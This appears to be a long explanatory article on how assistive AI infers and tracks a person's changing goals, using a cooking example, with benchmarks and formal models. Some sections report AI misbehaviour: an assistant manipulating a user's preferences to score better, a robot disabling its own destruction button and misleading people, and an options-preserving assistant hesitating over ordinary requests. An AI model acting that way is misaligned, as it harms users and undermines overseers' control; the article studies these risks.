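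The assistant may also be the one who is wrong. Maya may have bought cream on the way home and left it in her bag. A person who believes every reminder, like Zhu and colleagues' simulated users, would give up a true belief for a false one. The assistant should therefore tell her that it saw no cream in the fridge and let her say whether there is some elsewhere. When a mistake could hurt someone, the assistant may need to act before the disagreement is settled. If Maya asks for a jar of pesto that she wrongly thinks is free of nuts, the assistant should tell her what is on the label before handing her the jar.

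## How is the model revised when the task changes?

While the soup simmers, Maya starts slicing bread for tomorrow's lunches. Nearly everything in the assistant's partner model is about soup, so it will hand her the stock if it keeps the whole model. But discarding everything would make it let the soup burn, and it may chop walnuts on the board she needs for her guest's garlic bread.

### Four kinds of change

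The smallest change is a new detail about the same goal, such as Maya saying the soup should serve six. Her earlier actions and words still count as evidence, so the assistant drops the hypotheses that don't fit the new detail and rescales the probabilities of the rest.

When a detail changes, the assistant can't simply add the new one to what it knows. If Maya now says eight people instead of six, no hypothesis fits both numbers, so every hypothesis would end up with a probability of zero. The assistant first has to remove the old number and everything it concluded from it, such as how much stock to thaw. It can do this only if it has recorded which conclusions depend on which details.

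A goal can also end, either because Maya has met it or because she has given it up, and the two call for different actions. Finished soup has to stay hot until the guests sit down, but if she has given up on the garlic bread, the oven and the loaf can be used for something else. Maya's behaviour may not show which has happened, since she stops working on the dish either way. The network in *The Automated Mapping of Plans for Plan Recognition* (2013) handles this by giving each goal three probabilities. In one example, an agent sees its partner on a reconnaissance mission move into some foliage, and concludes that the partner's goal of hiding is inactive with probability 0.03, active with 0.51 and achieved with 0.46. If the assistant were similarly unsure about the garlic bread, it could check before putting the loaf away.

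When Maya turns to the lunches, she switches tasks, so the assistant should stop using the dish she was making to predict her next move. It needs a new submodel, with bread, fillings and lunch boxes in place of cream and stock. But the soup is unfinished, so the assistant should set the old submodel aside rather than delete it. What it has learned about Maya herself, such as how reliably she acts and how often she forgets things, carries over to the new task.

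The guest's allergy may also carry over to the new task. It matters, whatever the dish, for as long as the work could affect something the guest might eat. Tomorrow's sandwiches can contain walnuts if the guest won't be eating them, but tonight's bread board still has to stay free of walnuts.

| Change | Keep | Discard | Rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|
| New detail: the soup is for six | All earlier evidence | Hypotheses that don't fit | Nothing |
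| Changed detail: it is for eight | The dish and the other details | The old number and what followed from it | Quantities and timing |
| Goal met or given up | Other goals, and constraints that still apply | Predictions that she will work on it | The plan for freed ingredients and equipment |
| Switch to the lunches | Facts about Maya, the allergy, the unfinished soup | The soup as a guide to her next move | The list of likely goals and the submodel |

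### Noticing a switch she doesn't mention

If Maya announces each change, the assistant mainly has to interpret her words. If she silently picks up the bread knife, it has to decide whether she has switched tasks or is still making soup, but in an unusual way.

A filter that assumes a fixed goal adapts slowly, because it gives old actions as much weight as new ones. The usual remedy is to allow a small probability h that the goal changes before each action, as the ghost-hunting dog in CAPIR did for its subtasks. With two goals, let $p_{t-1}$ be the probability of soup after the previous action, and let λ be how many times likelier the latest action is under soup than under lunches. The new odds of soup are then

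$$\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = \lambda\,\frac{(1-h)\,p_{t-1} + h\,(1-p_{t-1})}{h\,p_{t-1} + (1-h)\,(1-p_{t-1})}.$$

This is CAPIR's update for two goals, written as odds. When h is zero, it reduces to the ordinary update.

In this example, soup and lunches start out equally likely, and each action favours one over the other by 4 to 1. Maya takes five actions that favour soup, then switches to actions that favour lunches.

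| Actions favouring lunches so far | Probability of soup, fixed goal | Probability of soup, h = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 98.2% |
| 1 | 99.6% | 77.9% |
| 2 | 98.5% | 43.0% |
| 3 | 94.1% | 16.2% |
| 4 | 80.0% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 50.0% | 2.8% |
| 6 | 20.0% | 2.0% |

The fixed-goal filter needs six lunch actions before it rates lunches as more likely than soup, and the switching filter needs two. The gap widens the longer Maya works on soup before changing tasks. After 500 soup actions, the fixed-goal filter would need 501 lunch actions, while the switching filter would still need two.

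Glaze, Kable and Gold (2015) explain this difference in *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments*. They derived the same rule for decisions between two alternatives and showed that its effect depends on how close the probabilities are to even. When they are close to even, the filter keeps a fraction of about 1 − 2h of its previous log odds, so old evidence gradually loses its influence. When one alternative is nearly certain, the odds in its favor before the next observation can't exceed (1 − h)/h, which is 19 to 1 for h = 0.05. This limit holds however much evidence favors soup, so a few contrary actions can always reverse the odds.

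### The price of reacting quickly

The switching filter raises more false alarms than the fixed-goal filter. Suppose Maya sticks to her soup, but one action in five looks more like packing lunches. Odds of 4 to 1 imply this rate if there are only two kinds of action. Over 60 actions, there is an 87 per cent chance that two misleading ones will come in a row at least once, and each time they do, the switching filter will rate lunches as more likely than soup. The fixed-goal filter, after five actions that point to soup, has only about a 1 in 4,000 chance of ever making that mistake, however long she cooks.

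With h lowered to 0.01, the assistant needs three contrary actions in a row to infer a switch after a long stretch of soup-making, and the chance of such a run in 60 actions is about 32 per cent. It also takes one action longer to notice a real switch. No value of h removes this trade-off, but clearer evidence reduces it. One action that favoured lunches by 15 to 1, such as taking out the lunch boxes, would be enough even with h at 0.05. The assistant can also ask whether she is starting on the lunches before it rebuilds its submodel, since a short question is less trouble than clearing away the soup ingredients by mistake.

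People seem to use a rule like this when they interpret others. In one experiment by Baker and colleagues, 16 people watched aliens walk through mazes and rated which of three places each was heading for. Their ratings correlated at 0.97 with a model that let the goal change after any move, and at 0.82 with one that kept it fixed. In some mazes, an alien walked around a wall instead of through a gap in it, which suggested that it wasn't heading for place B, and then turned towards B. People promptly changed their answer to B, while the fixed-goal model still favoured place A. A rule that considered only the latest move correlated at 0.96 overall, but it didn't account for the walk around the wall when the latest move was ambiguous.

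The fixed-goal model fitted people's ratings best with the Boltzmann parameter β at 0.5, while the model with changing goals fitted best at 2. The fixed-goal model could not represent a switch to a new goal, so it treated purposeful moves as noise. A low β can therefore signal that the model is missing a goal, which the person may have only just adopted.

In the maze experiment, the best-fitting probability of a goal change was 0.25 per move, which would be far too high for a kitchen. Even h = 0.05 implies a new goal every 20 actions on average. An assistant could estimate h from Maya's past evenings. People can learn such rates without being told them. Glaze and colleagues showed participants a series of stars and asked which of two triangles had produced each one. The probability that the source would switch varied between blocks from 5 to 95 per cent. Participants adapted to these rates,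 but imperfectly, as the rates that best explained their choices correlated at 0.72 with the true ones.

A constant h is also a simplification, because people are more likely to leave some goals than others. *Building momentum* presents a model of how people persist with long-term goals, in which the probability of staying with the current goal G is

$$p_{\text{stay}} = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-c - c_G - \beta_g A_G)}.$$

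Here c is the penalty for switching, $c_G$ is a tendency to keep the present goal, $A_G$ is how much more valuable that goal is than the best alternative, and $\beta_g$ sets how much the difference matters. If $c + c_G$ is 2 and $\beta_g A_G$ is 1 while Maya is stirring the sauce, she stays with the soup with probability 0.95. Once the soup only has to simmer, she gains less by standing over it. If $\beta_g A_G$ falls to −1, the probability drops to 0.73. An assistant that raised h whenever a dish needed no attention would notice real switches sooner and give fewer false alarms during the busy stages.

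### Bringing back goals that have dropped off the list

The switching filter can only move probability between goals the assistant is still considering. If the assistant is considering only mushroom soup, lasagne and cauliflower cheese, the probability of lunches stays at zero however much sliced bread it sees.

In *I've Changed My Mind* (2025), a robot avoids this problem by keeping a complete bank of the goals its partner might have. When it detects a switch, it updates its probabilities over the bank and changes how it helps. It helps with the most likely destination while steering towards intersections where the partner's next choice will reveal more about their goal. In a kitchen, the assistant might leave the stock and the lunch boxes equally close to Maya and see which she takes. But no designer can write a complete bank for a household, so the assistant needs a way to add goals during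 the task.

*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) presents a particle filter for robots that share control with a person. The filter weights each guess at the person's goal by, for example, how closely the person's input matches the move the robot would make for that goal. A model then produces the next set of guesses, which can be larger or smaller than the last. The new set can include goals that were missing from the previous one, much as GOOD proposes new goals after each exchange in a conversation.

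The switching probability can pay for these proposals. Say the assistant reserves 0.05 for a newly proposed goal and divides the other 0.95 among the three dinners. Maya takes out a lunch box, an action with probability 0.4 if she is packing lunches and 0.01 if she is making any of the dinners. The probability of lunches becomes

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.4}{0.05 \times 0.4 + 0.95 \times 0.01} \approx 0.68.$$

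The assistant now considers lunches more likely than all the dinners combined, though it wasn't tracking them a moment earlier.

The calculation works only if the assistant tests the new goal against the right actions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' open-ended search tests each proposed goal against everything the person has done since the start, which makes sense if the person has had only one goal. By that test, making lunches would score badly because it doesn't explain the butter, flour and stock. But a goal that Maya adopted a minute ago has to explain only what she has done since then. The assistant doesn't know exactly when she changed tasks, so it can compare the possibilities that she started on the lunches one, two or three actions ago.

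Almost any goal can explain a single action, so the assistant has to lower an explanation's probability for each switch of goal it includes. If the explanation is that Maya went from soup to lunches and back, it includes two switches, which multiply its probability by about 0.0025 when h is 0.05. The assistant therefore shouldn't explain every odd movement as a brief change of goal. But once Maya has left the soup unfinished, the assistant should consider her more likely to return to it than to start any particular new task.

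### What language models do when a request changes

An assistant built on a language model may have no explicit filter. It reads the whole conversation, including requests that no longer apply, and has to work out what the person wants now. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) tested how well nine models do this. They defined three kinds of transition. In their example, someone looking for a restaurant in New York may reveal a detail (she is vegan), revise one (she now wants Brooklyn) or switch to a related task (booking a table). After a switch, some details from the earlier task still apply, and the model has to decide which ones.

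Tack and colleagues wrote each conversation backwards from an existing problem whose answer a program could check. The last turn always led to the original problem, and the earlier turns contained details that the user would later change or tasks that led up to that problem. Each conversation in the main test had two reveals, two revisions and two switches over at most seven turns. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved when it received the full request in one message, then the percentage when the request changed during the conversation.

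| Model | School maths | Database queries | Web research | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 98 → 82 | 72 → 66 | 49 → 34 | 72 → 0 |
| GPT 5.2 | 99 → 83 | 77 → 61 | 53 → 50 | 80 → 62 |
| GPT 5.5 | 99 → 80.5 | 80 → 71 | 65 → 57 | 86 → 80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98 → 82 | 75 → 72 | 51 → 40 | 86 → 84 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5 → 78.5 | 76 → 53 | 36 → 15 | 76 → 76 |
| Grok 4.20 | 97.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 67 | 50 → 33 | 84 → 0 |
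| Kimi K2.5 | 97 → 75.5 | 72 → 66 | 44 → 30 | 82 → 70 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 68 | 55 → 52 | 86 → 72 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 95.5 → 73.5 | 61 → 56 | 17 → 5 | 56 → 0 |

The maths results are the most persuasive, because every model solved nearly all the problems in one message and then lost at least 15 points. The zeros for software repair are less persuasive, because several models used up their allowance of 100 tool calls per turn, mostly by searching through files. Tack and colleagues doubled the allowance for DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.6, which also tended to run out, so the models in that column didn't all have the same limit. The software test had only 50 problems, and the database and research tests had 100 each, so differences of a few points could be chance.

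In maths and database queries, switches caused the most trouble. On the maths problems, GPT 5.5 scored 96 per cent with two reveals, 97 with two revisions and 87.5 with two switches. When Tack and colleagues had GPT 5.1 state the user's current intent after each turn, it was right at least 96 per cent of the time after reveals and revisions, but only 89 per cent after one switch and 82 per cent after two. Models also did worse when further details arrived after a switch, apparently because they had difficulty combining those details with the earlier information that still applied. Maya's assistant faces this difficulty if she mentions the allergy while making soup, turns to the lunches and then changes the filling.

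Accurately restating the user's current request in every turn recovered only part of the accuracy GPT 5.5 lost after the user switched requests. After a switch, it answered 65 per cent of the database questions correctly without the restatements and 75 per cent with them, compared with 80 per cent when given a single message.

### Keeping a list of current requirements

In the restaurant example, the user never simply drops a requirement. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) include this case in IntentFlux, a set of tests described in *When Users Change Their Minds*. They treat what the user wants as a set of requirements, and the user can add, delete or replace a requirement. In some conversations the user replaces an earlier value, and in some the user withdraws an earlier requirement. The researchers kept a withdrawn requirement in the tests only if obeying it would change the score, so that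 ignoring the withdrawal would measurably lower the score.

Gemini 3.5 Flash attempted the same 627 tasks at three levels of difficulty, with more outdated information in the conversations at each level. Its mean score fell from 0.476 to 0.419 to 0.384, where 1 is a perfect score. The drop was largest in one set of programming tasks, from 0.582 to 0.273, while scores rose slightly on tasks that involved calling software functions. The conversations also grew from about 13 turns to 37, so the fall can't be attributed to outdated information alone.

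In a separate experiment, the length of the conversation explained little of the loss. On 125 tasks, another model, Qwen3.5-122B, scored 0.778 when it got the final request in one message and 0.734 when it got the request at the start, followed by many turns in which nothing changed. It scored 0.469 in conversations with the same number of turns and real changes.

Zhang and colleagues then tried StateForge, a remedy that keeps an explicit list of current requirements. A language model updates the list after each message from the user, removing any requirement the user has replaced or withdrawn and any conclusions that depended on it. If Maya decides against cream, for example, the model should also remove the plan to send out for some. StateForge places the list just before the user's latest message, and a final check catches answers in the wrong format.

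| Method, using Qwen3.5-122B on 125 tasks | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.367 |
| Rolling summary of the conversation | 0.354 |
| Two-stage compression of the conversation | 0.392 |
| StateForge | 0.467 |
| Conversation plus a perfect list | 0.549 |
| Final request in one message | 0.778 |

StateForge raised the score by 0.100, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.030 to 0.171. Summaries helped little or not at all, perhaps because a summary can keep both the old value and the new one without making clear which applies. But the experiment doesn't show that the explicit list caused the gain. In a second run, the full system scored 0.428 and a simple recap that used as many model calls and as much text scored 0.441, a difference well within chance. Writing out the current request in any form may help as much as StateForge's more careful tracking.

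Scores also vary between parts of the study. At medium difficulty, Qwen3.5-122B scores 0.240 on these tasks in a comparison of eight models but 0.367 in the StateForge test, so comparing scores within one experiment is safer than comparing them across experiments.

An assistant might also do better if it planned the lunches from its current list alone and consulted the old conversation only when something was missing. The model scored 0.229 lower with a perfect list and the old conversation than with a single message, although it had the correct final request in both cases. The risk of relying on the list is that any mistake in it would go uncorrected. A household device could keep such a list, since a tracker with 9 billion parameters did about as well as one with 122 billion.

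Reading the request back to the person may be simpler still. Zhang and colleagues also tested Qwen3.5-122B on 100 interactive tasks, such as arranging deliveries. Its average partial-success score fell from 0.697 to 0.594 when the simulated user changed the request, but was 0.720 when the user restated the final request at the end. Its complete success rate was 0.190 in all three cases. Maya's assistant could therefore ask, "Four boxes, no cheese, and leave the soup on low?" before it starts on the lunches.

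These tests leave out much of what makes Maya's evening difficult. Programs played the users and stated every change in words, while Maya may just pick up the bread knife. Tack and colleagues often introduced changes with stock phrases and made at most one kind of change to any detail in a turn. Neither study asked models to return to a half-finished task, so a model that forgot the soup while packing lunches would not have scored worse. The tests also didn't cover false beliefs. The researchers planned all the changes in advance, so nothing the models did could affect what the users wanted. Newer models than the ones tested are now available.

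### When the assistant causes the change

A real assistant can affect what Maya wants. If it keeps remarking that soup is a lot of work, she may settle for toast. Both studies treat the user's latest request as the right one, and an assistant that follows this rule will drop the soup and make toast. Following the request is reasonable in itself, but it becomes dangerous when the assistant also plans ahead, or learns by trial and error, to satisfy whatever Maya wants at the time. It can then succeed more often by making her easier to please.

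Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, analyse this problem with a Markov decision process in which the person's wishes can change along with the state of the world. Here $\theta_t$ represents her state of mind at time t, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and it sets how she would score each step. The assistant's actions can affect the next $\theta$. An assistant that always serves her present wishes maximises

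$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}),$$

where H is the number of steps it plans for. It can raise this total by improving dinner or by changing the wishes that score it.

Suppose Maya wants soup and would rate help with it at 5 points per step. Nagging her about the work takes one step, which she would rate at −10, but afterwards she would want toast and rate help with that at 8 points per step. With three steps left, helping with the soup earns 15 points and nagging earns −10 + 16 = 6. With ten steps left, the totals are 50 for the soup and −10 + 72 = 62 for nagging, so an assistant that plans that far ahead will nag. But the Maya who wanted soup might rate help with the toast at only 1 point per step, which would bring the ten-step total for nagging to −10 + 9 = −1.

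Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for cases where a person has two possible sets of wishes and cannot return to the first after changing to the second. If the assistant can get a higher long-run average score after the change than before it, then causing the change is its best strategy whenever it plans far enough ahead. Planning less far ahead can remove that incentive but may create others. A recommender that considers only the next click has an incentive to show clickbait, while one that plans further ahead may avoid it because disappointed users stop trusting its recommendations.

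An assistant could score its actions by some other set of wishes. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possibilities, and each has a serious drawback.

| Whose wishes count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The assistant gains by making her easier to please |
| The person's at the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| The person's at the start | The assistant holds her to wishes she has outgrown |
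| Those she would have had without the assistant | It can't help her reach better ones |
| Hers at each moment, provided the assistant doesn't alter how they develop | It may be able to do almost nothing |
| Hers at each moment, looking only one step ahead | Some influence pays off immediately |
| A set that someone has chosen as correct | Someone has to make that choice |
| All those she might come to have, none of which may rate the result below inaction | Inaction may be the only option left |

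Scoring by Maya's wishes at the start, which seems the safest choice, would make the assistant carry on with the soup after she had decided, for good reasons of her own, to order a takeaway. It can also push someone into a life they dislike. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate it once he became one. An assistant that served his original ambition would urge him to write and keep him writing.

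Forbidding all influence would go too far. When the assistant tells Maya that there is no cream, she may switch from cream soup to leek soup. This counts as influence under Carroll and colleagues' definition, because her state of mind develops differently from how it would have if the assistant had done nothing. Nagging her into having toast also counts. The same mathematical structure can describe welcome influence or manipulation, depending on the situation it represents, so the assistant can't always tell them apart from the structure alone.

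Within a single evening, the assistant could judge whether to make a remark by what Maya wanted before hearing it, and then help with whatever she wants afterwards. By that rule, it should tell her about the cream, because that helps her make a good dinner. It should not nag her, because while she still wants soup, she would score nagging at −1 and help with the soup at 50. The rule works less well over many evenings. The assistant might lead her from fresh soup to tinned soup, and then from tinned soup to toast. Each step would be acceptable to her given what she wanted the day before, but she would have refused toast when she first asked for soup.

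## Is an explicit model of the person needed at all?

Most of the methods so far use a partner model that someone could write down, such as a list of dishes with a probability for each. These models take effort to build, and they fail when the true goal or belief isn't in them. Engineers have tried two ways of doing without one. The first is to train a neural network on many episodes of helping, so that the network's internal state takes the place of the partner model. The second is to design an assistant that acts so that Maya can reach many different goals, without trying to find out which one she has.

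### Training a network to infer the goal

AssistanceZero, the system that Laidlaw and colleagues built for their Minecraft game, takes the first approach. In the game, a person builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant can't see, and the assistant helps by placing and breaking blocks. The world has 1,100 locations (11 × 10 × 10), and each holds one of ten block types, counting air. Each correct placement or removal adds a point to the partners' score, and each incorrect one subtracts a point.

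A neural network with a memory reads everything both partners have done so far. It has four outputs, called heads:

- The policy head gives a probability for each action the assistant could take.
- The value head estimates the total reward still to come.
- The goal head gives, for each location, the probability of each block type in the finished house.
- The human-action head gives a probability for each thing the person might do next.

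The assistant uses these heads in a tree search, which tries possible sequences of moves before choosing one. AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go at a superhuman level, searches in a similar way, but it knows the rules and can tell who has won. An assistant doesn't know what the person will do next or which blocks are correct, so AssistanceZero adds the last two heads to predict both.

Each simulated sequence starts from the present history h. The search picks the assistant action a with the highest value of

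$$Q(h,a) + c\,\pi(a \mid h)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(h,b)}}{1+N(h,a)}.$$

Q is the average result of earlier simulations that tried this action, π is the policy head's probability for it, N counts how many times the search has tried each action, and c sets how much to explore. The formula favours actions that have done well or that look promising but have had few trials. The search then draws a move for the person from the human-action head, works out the new arrangement of blocks, and scores it with the goal head. It repeats these steps until it reaches a situation it hasn't simulated before, where the value head estimates the score from there on. After many simulations, the assistant favours the actions the search tried most often.

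If the goal head gives a probability p that an empty location should hold an oak plank, placing one there earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average. At p = 0.7 that is a gain of 0.4 points, and below p = 0.5 it is a loss.

The goal head produces 1,100 × 10 = 11,000 numbers. Because the game scores each block separately, these are enough to compute the expected reward of any single placement, so the assistant doesn't need a probability for each of the roughly 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses.

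But separate predictions can't show which blocks are likely to match. Suppose a wall of ten blocks will be all oak or all stone, with equal probability. The goal head gives each block a 50 per cent chance of being oak. If those predictions are treated as independent, the chance that all ten blocks match is only 0.2 per cent, when it should be 100 per cent. The network can partly make up for this once the person places one oak block, by using the longer history to raise the probability of oak for the other nine together. The way its predictions change then reflects what it has learned about walls, although no single set of predictions contains that information.

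This would matter more in a kitchen, where ingredients are of little use in the wrong combination. If Maya is equally likely to be making mushroom soup or a lasagne without mushrooms, an assistant that predicts each ingredient separately gives mushrooms and pasta sheets a probability of 0.5 each. Multiplying these probabilities gives a 25 per cent chance that she needs both, when the true chance is zero.

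### Why ordinary reinforcement learning failed

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts a policy directly from the rewards it receives. PPO easily learned to build houses when given the blueprint, but without it, the assistant trained with PPO contributed nothing. After the researchers changed the network and the rewards, the best version built 7 per cent of the house and reduced a simulated partner's actions from 200 to 191. With the same partner, AssistanceZero built 27 per cent and reduced the partner's actions to 158.

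Laidlaw and colleagues think PPO failed because it had to learn to predict the house and act on its predictions at the same time, from very noisy rewards. The shared reward also depends on what the person does, and a sensible guess about the house will sometimes lose a point. An untrained assistant that picks one of the ten block types at random would lose 0.8 points per placement on average. Early in training, the clearest pattern in the rewards is that placing blocks loses points, so the assistant learns to do almost nothing. One of the changes rewarded the assistant only for its own actions. This made the signal clearer but could encourage the assistant to stop the person from building so that it could do the work itself.

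AssistanceZero learns to predict the house and the person's next move separately from learning how to act. During training, the program has the blueprint and the person's actual next move, so it can correct both predictions directly, even when the assistant's action turned out badly. The search was useful mainly during training, and the assistant did just as well when the researchers switched it off afterwards and let the policy head choose every action. By then the network had learned to infer the goal and choose how to help without explicit planning.

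### Choosing a person to train with

The network still has to learn from a simulated person, so this approach moves the explicit model of human behaviour into training. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight such models. Two used reinforcement learning to build houses efficiently, and one of these approximated Boltzmann-rational behaviour. Three imitated recordings of five people who built 18 houses in total, nine of them with a human assistant. The other three combined imitation with tree search, so they acted like the people in the recordings but also planned towards the blueprint.

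The table compares the best imitator, the best combined model and the two efficient builders with real people. Prediction error measures how poorly a model predicted people's actions when they built alone.

| Model of the person | Prediction error | House finished after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 12.23 | 99% |
| Reinforcement learning (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
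| Imitation with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The efficient builders predicted people badly and built much faster than people do. The imitator predicted individual actions best but built slowly, apparently because its small mistakes accumulated. Adding planning to the imitator made its speed realistic with little loss of accuracy. Assistants trained with these combined models worked best with the other simulated people, and those trained with the efficient builders did worst. The Boltzmann formula that most explicit partner models rely on may therefore describe people poorly when there are thousands of possible actions.

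The final assistant, which trained with the best combined model, reduced that model's actions from 245 to 179 and built about 26 per cent of the house. An assistant fine-tuned to imitate a human expert built about 3 per cent and saved only four actions.

Sixteen people then built a house under several conditions, in varying orders: alone, with each of these assistants, and with an experienced human player. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitator's at 1.7 and the human's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several liked how it responded to corrections. For example, if it had built a wall too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it broke the rest.

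The imitator was a weak baseline because it learned from only nine recorded sessions of expert help. The game also left out most of what makes Maya hard to help. The blueprint never changed, and the players could see it overlaid on the world, so they had little chance to form false beliefs. To get a network to handle the missing cream, an engineer would need a simulated person who sometimes makes that mistake.

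### Keeping the person's options open

The second approach builds on *empowerment*, a measure of how much a person's actions can affect what happens later. In a predictable world, it is the logarithm of the number of different states the person can reach. An empowering assistant tries to increase what the person can do, whereas relative reachability, described earlier, aims to keep states reachable for the assistant.

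*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) compared this approach with goal inference in a small grid. Heavy blocks trapped a simulated person, and an assistant could move the blocks. The table shows how often the person reached the goal in 100 trials and the average number of steps in the successful trials.

| Assistant | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them correct | 100%, 4.4 steps | 100%, 2.6 steps |
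| Infers the goal from two candidates, neither correct | 92%, 4.5 steps | 55%, 3.3 steps |
| Infers the goal from every space in the grid | 90%, 4.4 steps | 50%, 2.3 steps |
| Increases empowerment | 100%, 5.2 steps | 100%, 4.8 steps |
| Knows the goal | 100%, 4.1 steps | 100%, 1.9 steps |

Goal inference worked best with a short list of possible goals that included the true one. With a wrong or very long list, the assistant sometimes pushed a block onto the person's goal. The person then stood beside the block and waited, which gave the assistant no new evidence, so neither moved again. A real person would probably have complained. The empowering assistant avoided this deadlock but took longer, because it cleared routes the person didn't need.

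*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to a language-model coding assistant. They reasoned that programmers have little influence over the result while typing code that anyone could predict, so the assistant should write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a real choice. Their method, Empower, cuts each of a set of human-written programs at a random point. It then trains the assistant to continue with the longest stretch of the original text whose total probability under a language model stays above a threshold.

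Suppose a kitchen assistant did the same with a threshold of 0.5. Maya has melted butter, and the next three steps are adding flour (probability 0.95), stirring (0.9) and pouring in stock (0.4). The running product is 0.95 after the first step, 0.86 after the second and 0.34 after the third, so the assistant adds the flour and stirs, then leaves the choice of liquid to her.

In a study, 18 programmers preferred Empower to a strong baseline 78 per cent of the time. They accepted its suggestions 31 per cent more often and later deleted 26 per cent fewer of the characters they had accepted. It also made 38 per cent fewer suggestions. Training it required no ratings from people or guesses about what each programmer wanted, but did require a language model that could identify predictable code. What is predictable depends on what programmers usually want, so a predictable suggestion may be wrong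 for a particular programmer.

### Measuring a person's power

Empowerment measures influence without saying whether a person can use it to get anything she might want. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, replaced it with a measure based on goals, and Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, gave that measure a firmer basis. For each goal g that a person might have, the 2026 version starts with her capability $C_g(s)$ of reaching it from state s. This is 1 if the goal is already met. Otherwise it is the probability that she will reach the goal if she tries, reduced by a discount for every step it takes. Her power, in bits, is

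$$I(s) = \log_2 \sum_g C_g(s)^{\zeta}.$$

If a person can reach any of eight goals with certainty and without delay, her power is 3 bits. Setting ζ above 1 favours reliable options. With ζ at 2, the value Heitzig and Potham suggest, two certain options give her 1 bit of power, while four options that each succeed half the time give her 0 bits.

They derive this formula from requirements that they think any measure of power should meet. For example, all goals count equally, and adding a goal the person can't reach doesn't change her power. Delaying every goal equally doesn't change which situation gives her more power. If she has two sets of goals that don't affect each other, her power over both together is the sum of her power over each. They prove that, given the capabilities, only a formula of this form meets all the requirements. They chose the formula for the capabilities themselves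 partly for simplicity.

Suppose Maya could make a salad or toast with certainty, soup with probability 0.8, or a pie with probability 0.2 because the oven is full of trays. Ignoring delays, her power is log₂(1 + 1 + 0.64 + 0.04), or about 1.42 bits. Fetching stock would raise the probability of soup to 0.95 and her power to 1.56 bits. Clearing the oven would raise the probability of the pie to 0.9 and her power to 1.79 bits, so the assistant would clear the oven whichever dish she was making.

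The measure can cover several people, and it protects those with the least power. With the setting that Heitzig and Potham chose in 2025, if Maya and her guest have 1 bit each, no increase in Maya's power can make up for taking away the guest's last bit. An assistant that knew about the nut allergy would therefore count a dinner the guest couldn't eat as a loss of the guest's power, without inferring how much Maya cares.

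### What the measure still assumes about the person

To calculate these capabilities, the assistant needs to know how Maya would act if she wanted soup, if she wanted a pie, and so on. It therefore keeps most of a partner model and leaves out only how likely she is to have each goal. The 2025 version assumes that people act partly from habit and partly by Boltzmann-rational planning, have fixed expectations about one another's behaviour, and prepare for the worst action the robot hasn't ruled out. Heitzig and Potham say they chose the last assumption because it gives the robot a reason to make clear commitments, not because it is realistic.

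Someone also has to decide which goals count, and the assistant needs a good model of how the world works. If that model includes Maya's false belief about the cream, the assistant can predict that telling her will raise her power, because she can then buy some or choose another dish. If it doesn't, the assistant has no more reason to tell her than if it assumed she already knew.

Ignoring the person's actual goal still takes a lot of computation, because the assistant has to estimate her chance of reaching every possible goal, including thousands she doesn't have. It can sample some of the goals and estimate the total, but in 2026 Heitzig and Potham left methods for large worlds to later work. In 2025, they tested a learning version in a small grid with one simulated person behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the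 way, without guessing where the person wanted to go.

Modelling the person's limits changes how the assistant helps. An assistant that maximised the older measure of empowerment would offer Maya as many options as possible. Under the new measure, the best number of options for a Boltzmann-rational person is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), because longer menus lead her to make more mistakes. With ζ at 2, that is about 6 options if β is 2 and 19 if β is 3. The assistant also has a reason to check her instructions. If Maya gives the wrong instruction 10 per cent of the time and each step carries a 1 per cent discount, her capability is highest with one confirmation, at 0.964, compared with 0.89 without a check and 0.958 with two.

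Other likely effects are less welcome. In Heitzig and Potham's analysis, the robot would usually let people pause it but disable a button that would destroy it, because people would then permanently lose its help. It might also mislead people about one another if that led them to cooperate better.

### When knowing the goal helps more

Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that Maya is making soup and a 5 per cent chance that she is making the pie. An assistant that used these probabilities would fetch the stock for the soup, but one that counted all goals equally would still clear the oven.

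Pursuing a goal can also mean giving up other options. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), which presents a way to estimate empowerment in larger worlds, describes this as perhaps the main risk of the approach. Once Maya pours stock over the mushrooms, she can no longer use them in a pie, so an assistant designed to preserve her options may hesitate to help with that step. Under Heitzig and Potham's measure, it should still obey her eventually, because refusing would put every goal that depends on its help out of her reach. But she may have to ask for help that a goal-inferring assistant would have offered.

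Heitzig and Potham suggest combining the approaches by weighting each goal by how likely the person is to have it. In the example, fetching stock adds 0.9 × (0.95² − 0.8²), or about 0.24, to the weighted sum, and clearing the oven adds 0.05 × (0.9² − 0.2²), or about 0.04. Early in the evening, when the weights are nearly equal, the assistant would keep Maya's options open. As it learned more, it would help more with the soup. Du and colleagues also suggest a hybrid, since an assistant that had blocked the person's true goal could unblock it by increasing the person's empowerment.

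### The case for a model that people can read

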